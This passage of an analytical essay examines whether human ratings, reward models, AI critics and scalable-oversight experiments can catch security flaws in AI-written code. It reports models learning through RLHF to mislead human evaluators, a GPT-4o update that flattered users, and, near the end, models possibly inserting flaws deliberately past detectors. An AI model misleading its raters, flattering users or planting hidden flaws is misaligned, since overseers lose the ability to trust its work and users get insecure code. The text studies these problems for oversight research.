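Suppose a model writes two registration pages for the same request. Page A stores passwords with a strong hash, page B uses MD5, and both pages work. Raters who don't know that MD5 is weak have no reason to prefer either page, so each wins about half of the comparisons. Reward models commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

Chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

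If each page wins half the time, the formula gives them equal scores, and training doesn't push the model towards either hash. If 60% of raters instead choose page B because its layout is tidier, B's score will be about 0.41 higher, and training will favour pages like B, including their use of MD5.

In practice, some raters would notice the flaw. The table is based on detection rates from the unprompted review experiments and on the assumption that everyone who notices the flaw chooses the secure page.

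| Share of raters who notice the flaw | Secure page wins if both look equally good | Secure page wins if 60% of the other raters prefer the insecure page's looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 3% (information leak) | 51.5% | 41.8% |
| 21% (MD5) | 60.5% | 52.6% |
| 65% (SQL injection) | 82.5% | 79.0% |

Training can make better use of weak judgement than a single sign-off can, because it combines many ratings. If only 21% of users notice MD5, the other 79% will accept the page. When raters who notice it at the same rate compare that page with a secure one that looks equally good, the secure page wins 60.5% of the time, and a reward model can learn from that. This majority becomes statistically significant after about 90 comparisons. The majority for the information leak is only 51.5%, so it needs about 4,300 comparisons involving that kind of flaw to reach significance, and a modest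 difference in looks would reverse it.

So ratings could plausibly teach a model to avoid SQL injection, and perhaps MD5, but probably not the leak. The real figures could be better or worse. Raters who see two programs side by side may wonder why the hashes differ, which reviewers of a single program have no reason to do. But a rater who believes MD5 is strong may count it in page B's favour.

### Approval before and after training

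The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on small, older models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs that a model had written before and after training. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The tasks were programming puzzles, so the mistakes were ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

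The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the AI wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. Their overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share of correct programs barely changed. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the code-writing model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The result is therefore evidence about weak tests as much as about human opinion.

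Another part of the experiment did use human preferences. The model answered questions about a long text and was rewarded based on choices that members of the public had made between chatbots' answers. Training on this reward raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. The reward caused this problem, and rewarding correctness instead largely fixed it. The model became more accurate, and people accepted its mistakes far less often.

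Later work found similar effects outside programming. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, and also made misleading language more common. One explanation, from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that preference data can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy.

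Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The new version flattered people. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users in a trial had rated it well.

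Flattery is easy to see, so users were able to complain about the update, and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a response without one can still be flawed, and few users would give a thumbs-down to a program that connects to the right server without checking the server's name.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tested a way to get better behaviour from imperfect ratings. It labelled training examples by how strict the evaluator was, then gave the finished model the label for a strict evaluator. On average, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, down from 47.9%. But the method failed in three of nine training runs, and the experiment did not test security.

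### Help from an AI critic

Another approach is to help raters judge better. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in ChatGPT's answers. It caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the AI-written reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time.

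One example in the paper uses the folder task from the Codex experiment by Perry and colleagues. ChatGPT's program checked the path in a similarly insecure way, and CriticGPT identified the flaw.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT alone, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms, and they rarely added comments of their own.

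The researchers also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT, which didn't search through several possible reviews for the best one, on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the criticism together, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without criticism, second raters did this for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% seems to cover only answers in which it had reported a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with.

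CriticGPT is now outdated, and the best AI reviewers in late 2026 find about three quarters of known flaws in one demanding test. But McAleese and colleagues left open the important question of whether better reviews lead to better-trained models. They assumed so because testing it would have been too expensive, and they warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### Supervisors, models and experts

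Critics like this are one product of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor can't fully check. This is hard to study because if nobody can check the work, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a way around this problem that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

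Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, using an answer key instead of experts. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about a story that participants didn't have time to read in full. Participants could question a chatbot that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
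| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, which is encouraging. But the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor wouldn't.

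A larger follow-up had a worse result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them talk to a model that was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer. In a second experiment, 106 people spent up to 20 minutes per question researching the model's answers online. They were right about 74% of the time, and the research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

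Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. They think people did well on the exam questions partly because they answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That works only if the supervisor knows things the model doesn't. Someone with no security training knows little about certificates or password hashing that the model doesn't, so with this strategy they would simply accept the code.

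In the first experiment, showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers did help them catch more of its mistakes, though their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. HILDE, the coding assistant that shows alternatives, may have helped its users for a similar reason.

Insecure code suits a sandwiching test well. An expert can often demonstrate the flaw with an attack, so grading doesn't depend on the grader's opinion, while a non-expert sees only a program that works. The model often has the necessary knowledge too, since the models in *Broken by Default* recognised most of their own flawed programs as insecure when researchers asked. This fits Bowman and colleagues' definition of misalignment, in which a model does a task badly by default but could do it well after a small intervention.

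Several experiments with coding assistants already have most of what is needed to test a method of supervision. Mousavi and colleagues, for instance, had developers without special security knowledge supervise Copilot and then graded the programs themselves. They didn't test a method of supervision, although asking Copilot for a security review afterwards came close to being one.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment presented as a sandwiching test, but it measures how well a system can help vibe coders work out what they want, not whether they can catch security flaws. The system asks users a series of multiple-choice questions, then writes a requirements document, which a grader compares with the user's real intentions. With GPT-5, the documents met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation.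 Most of the "users" were AI simulations, and the researchers graded documents because checking whole programs would have taken too much expertise. Users could answer "don't know", and most non-experts would probably do so if asked which password hash they preferred.

### Tests and exploits in place of opinion

The argument about ratings matters less because companies largely don't train coding models on people's opinions. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) describes running the code on test cases as the dominant source of rewards for training models to write code, and a tidy layout doesn't affect whether code passes a test.

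But functional tests can miss the same flaws as a rater who only runs the program. In every SusVibes task, both the flawed feature and the repaired one passed the project's functional tests, so a reward based on those tests would have scored them equally. Companies can add a reward for security, but it only affects training if it scores some programs higher than others. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) based 60% of its reward on tests and 40% on Bandit, a static analyser for Python. In the pilot, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program, so they all earned the full 40%. The programs may have been safe, or they may have had flaws that Bandit has no rule for, but either way the model could learn nothing from that part of the reward.

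Paul and colleagues compared about 50 reward models on pairs of programs in which one was better than the other in a known way. Choosing at random would pick the better program half the time.

| Reward model | Chose the more correct program | Chose the more secure program |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74% | 50% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 85% | 56% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 78% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 95% |

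AceCodeRM, trained on test results, often identified which program worked better but did no better than chance on security. Athene did much better, so the researchers' description of existing models as "largely unusable" for qualities such as security is slightly overstated. Their own model, Themis, chose correctly 95% of the time. They trained it partly on pairs of programs from real projects, before and after someone fixed a flaw.

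A reward model can therefore learn to judge security, given the right examples. *SecCodePRM* (2026) used such a model to pick the best of 20 candidate programs. The chosen program was both correct and secure more often than the program to which the writing model assigned the highest probability.

Exploits and proofs could make the reward even stricter, because neither depends on anyone's opinion, and a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. But somebody has to write the exploit or specify what the proof should establish. The repairs behind Themis also exist only because a developer noticed each flaw. These methods rely on people who have recognized a flaw instead of raters who can't see it, so they improve supervision a lot for known kinds of flaw but much less for other kinds.

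### Checks by organisations

To catch flaws that one developer misses, a company can hire security specialists, test its products by attacking them and run an AI reviewer on every change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that automatic review has become necessary because AI systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz described a reviewer that OpenAI runs on all proposed changes to its internal code.

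Reactions to that reviewer were 80% positive. This is useful to know, because developers ignore a tool that annoys them, but it is another approval rating, and a developer can like a helpful comment without knowing what the reviewer missed. Trębacz also named over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

Organisations can also combine the judgements of people who each know part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to measure an AI system's performance on tasks too broad for any single expert, using judgements from experts who can only rule answers out. A cryptographer, for example, might recognise that a password hash is unsafe without being able to judge the rest of the program. This method still needs a specialist for each kind of flaw.

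It isn't clear how much of this research AI companies use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and identifies no research on extending human oversight to very large amounts of AI output. OpenAI's code reviewer looks like a counterexample to the first claim, and Trębacz presents it as scalable oversight in practice. The disagreement may come from different definitions of scalable oversight, since better-known proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, are more elaborate than a reviewer that comments on code.

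The objection is strong for companies that do all this, but not for people who work alone. Outsiders reviewed Moltbook's security after the site was online.

### Flaws that surface later

A company can train its next model on flaws that attackers, researchers and customers find after release, rather than relying on user approval alone. Themis shows that this can work, since its security examples come from flaws that developers eventually repaired. People can also learn from the flaws they miss, as participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues seem to have done after seeing their first results.

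Those participants got their results within the same session, but subtle security flaws can take much longer to surface. Jallow and colleagues found that when a warning was added to a forum snippet after its code had entered a project, it came almost three years later on average. A model trained on last year's discoveries may also have learned nothing about flaws that are still unknown. A company that counts only reported flaws will think its code is more secure than it is.

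Discovering a security flaw after a user has approved the code improves future models more reliably than it protects current users, because fixing the code doesn't recover passwords that have already been stolen. The delay may not matter for a hobby project that stores nothing valuable.

### Accidents and intent

The security flaws considered in this argument are all mistakes, or copies of mistakes that people commonly make. Some researchers also worry that AI systems might introduce flaws on purpose, and Trębacz and colleagues mention both accidental and deliberate flaws as reasons to check AI-written code. Evidence about accidental flaws doesn't show how likely a model is to introduce flaws on purpose.

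It may also be a poor guide to how well a particular safeguard would work. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had been nearly perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to mislead. A method that catches accidental flaws could just as easily fail on deliberate ones.

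Human detection rates apply somewhat better to deliberate flaws. A line of code that calls MD5 is equally hard to judge whether the model chose it by mistake, on purpose or because researchers had rigged the assistant, as they did in several of the experiments. If a supervisor usually misses that line when it is an accident, their approval isn't good evidence that the model hasn't inserted it deliberately. These experiments provide no detection rate for deliberate flaws that don't resemble common mistakes.
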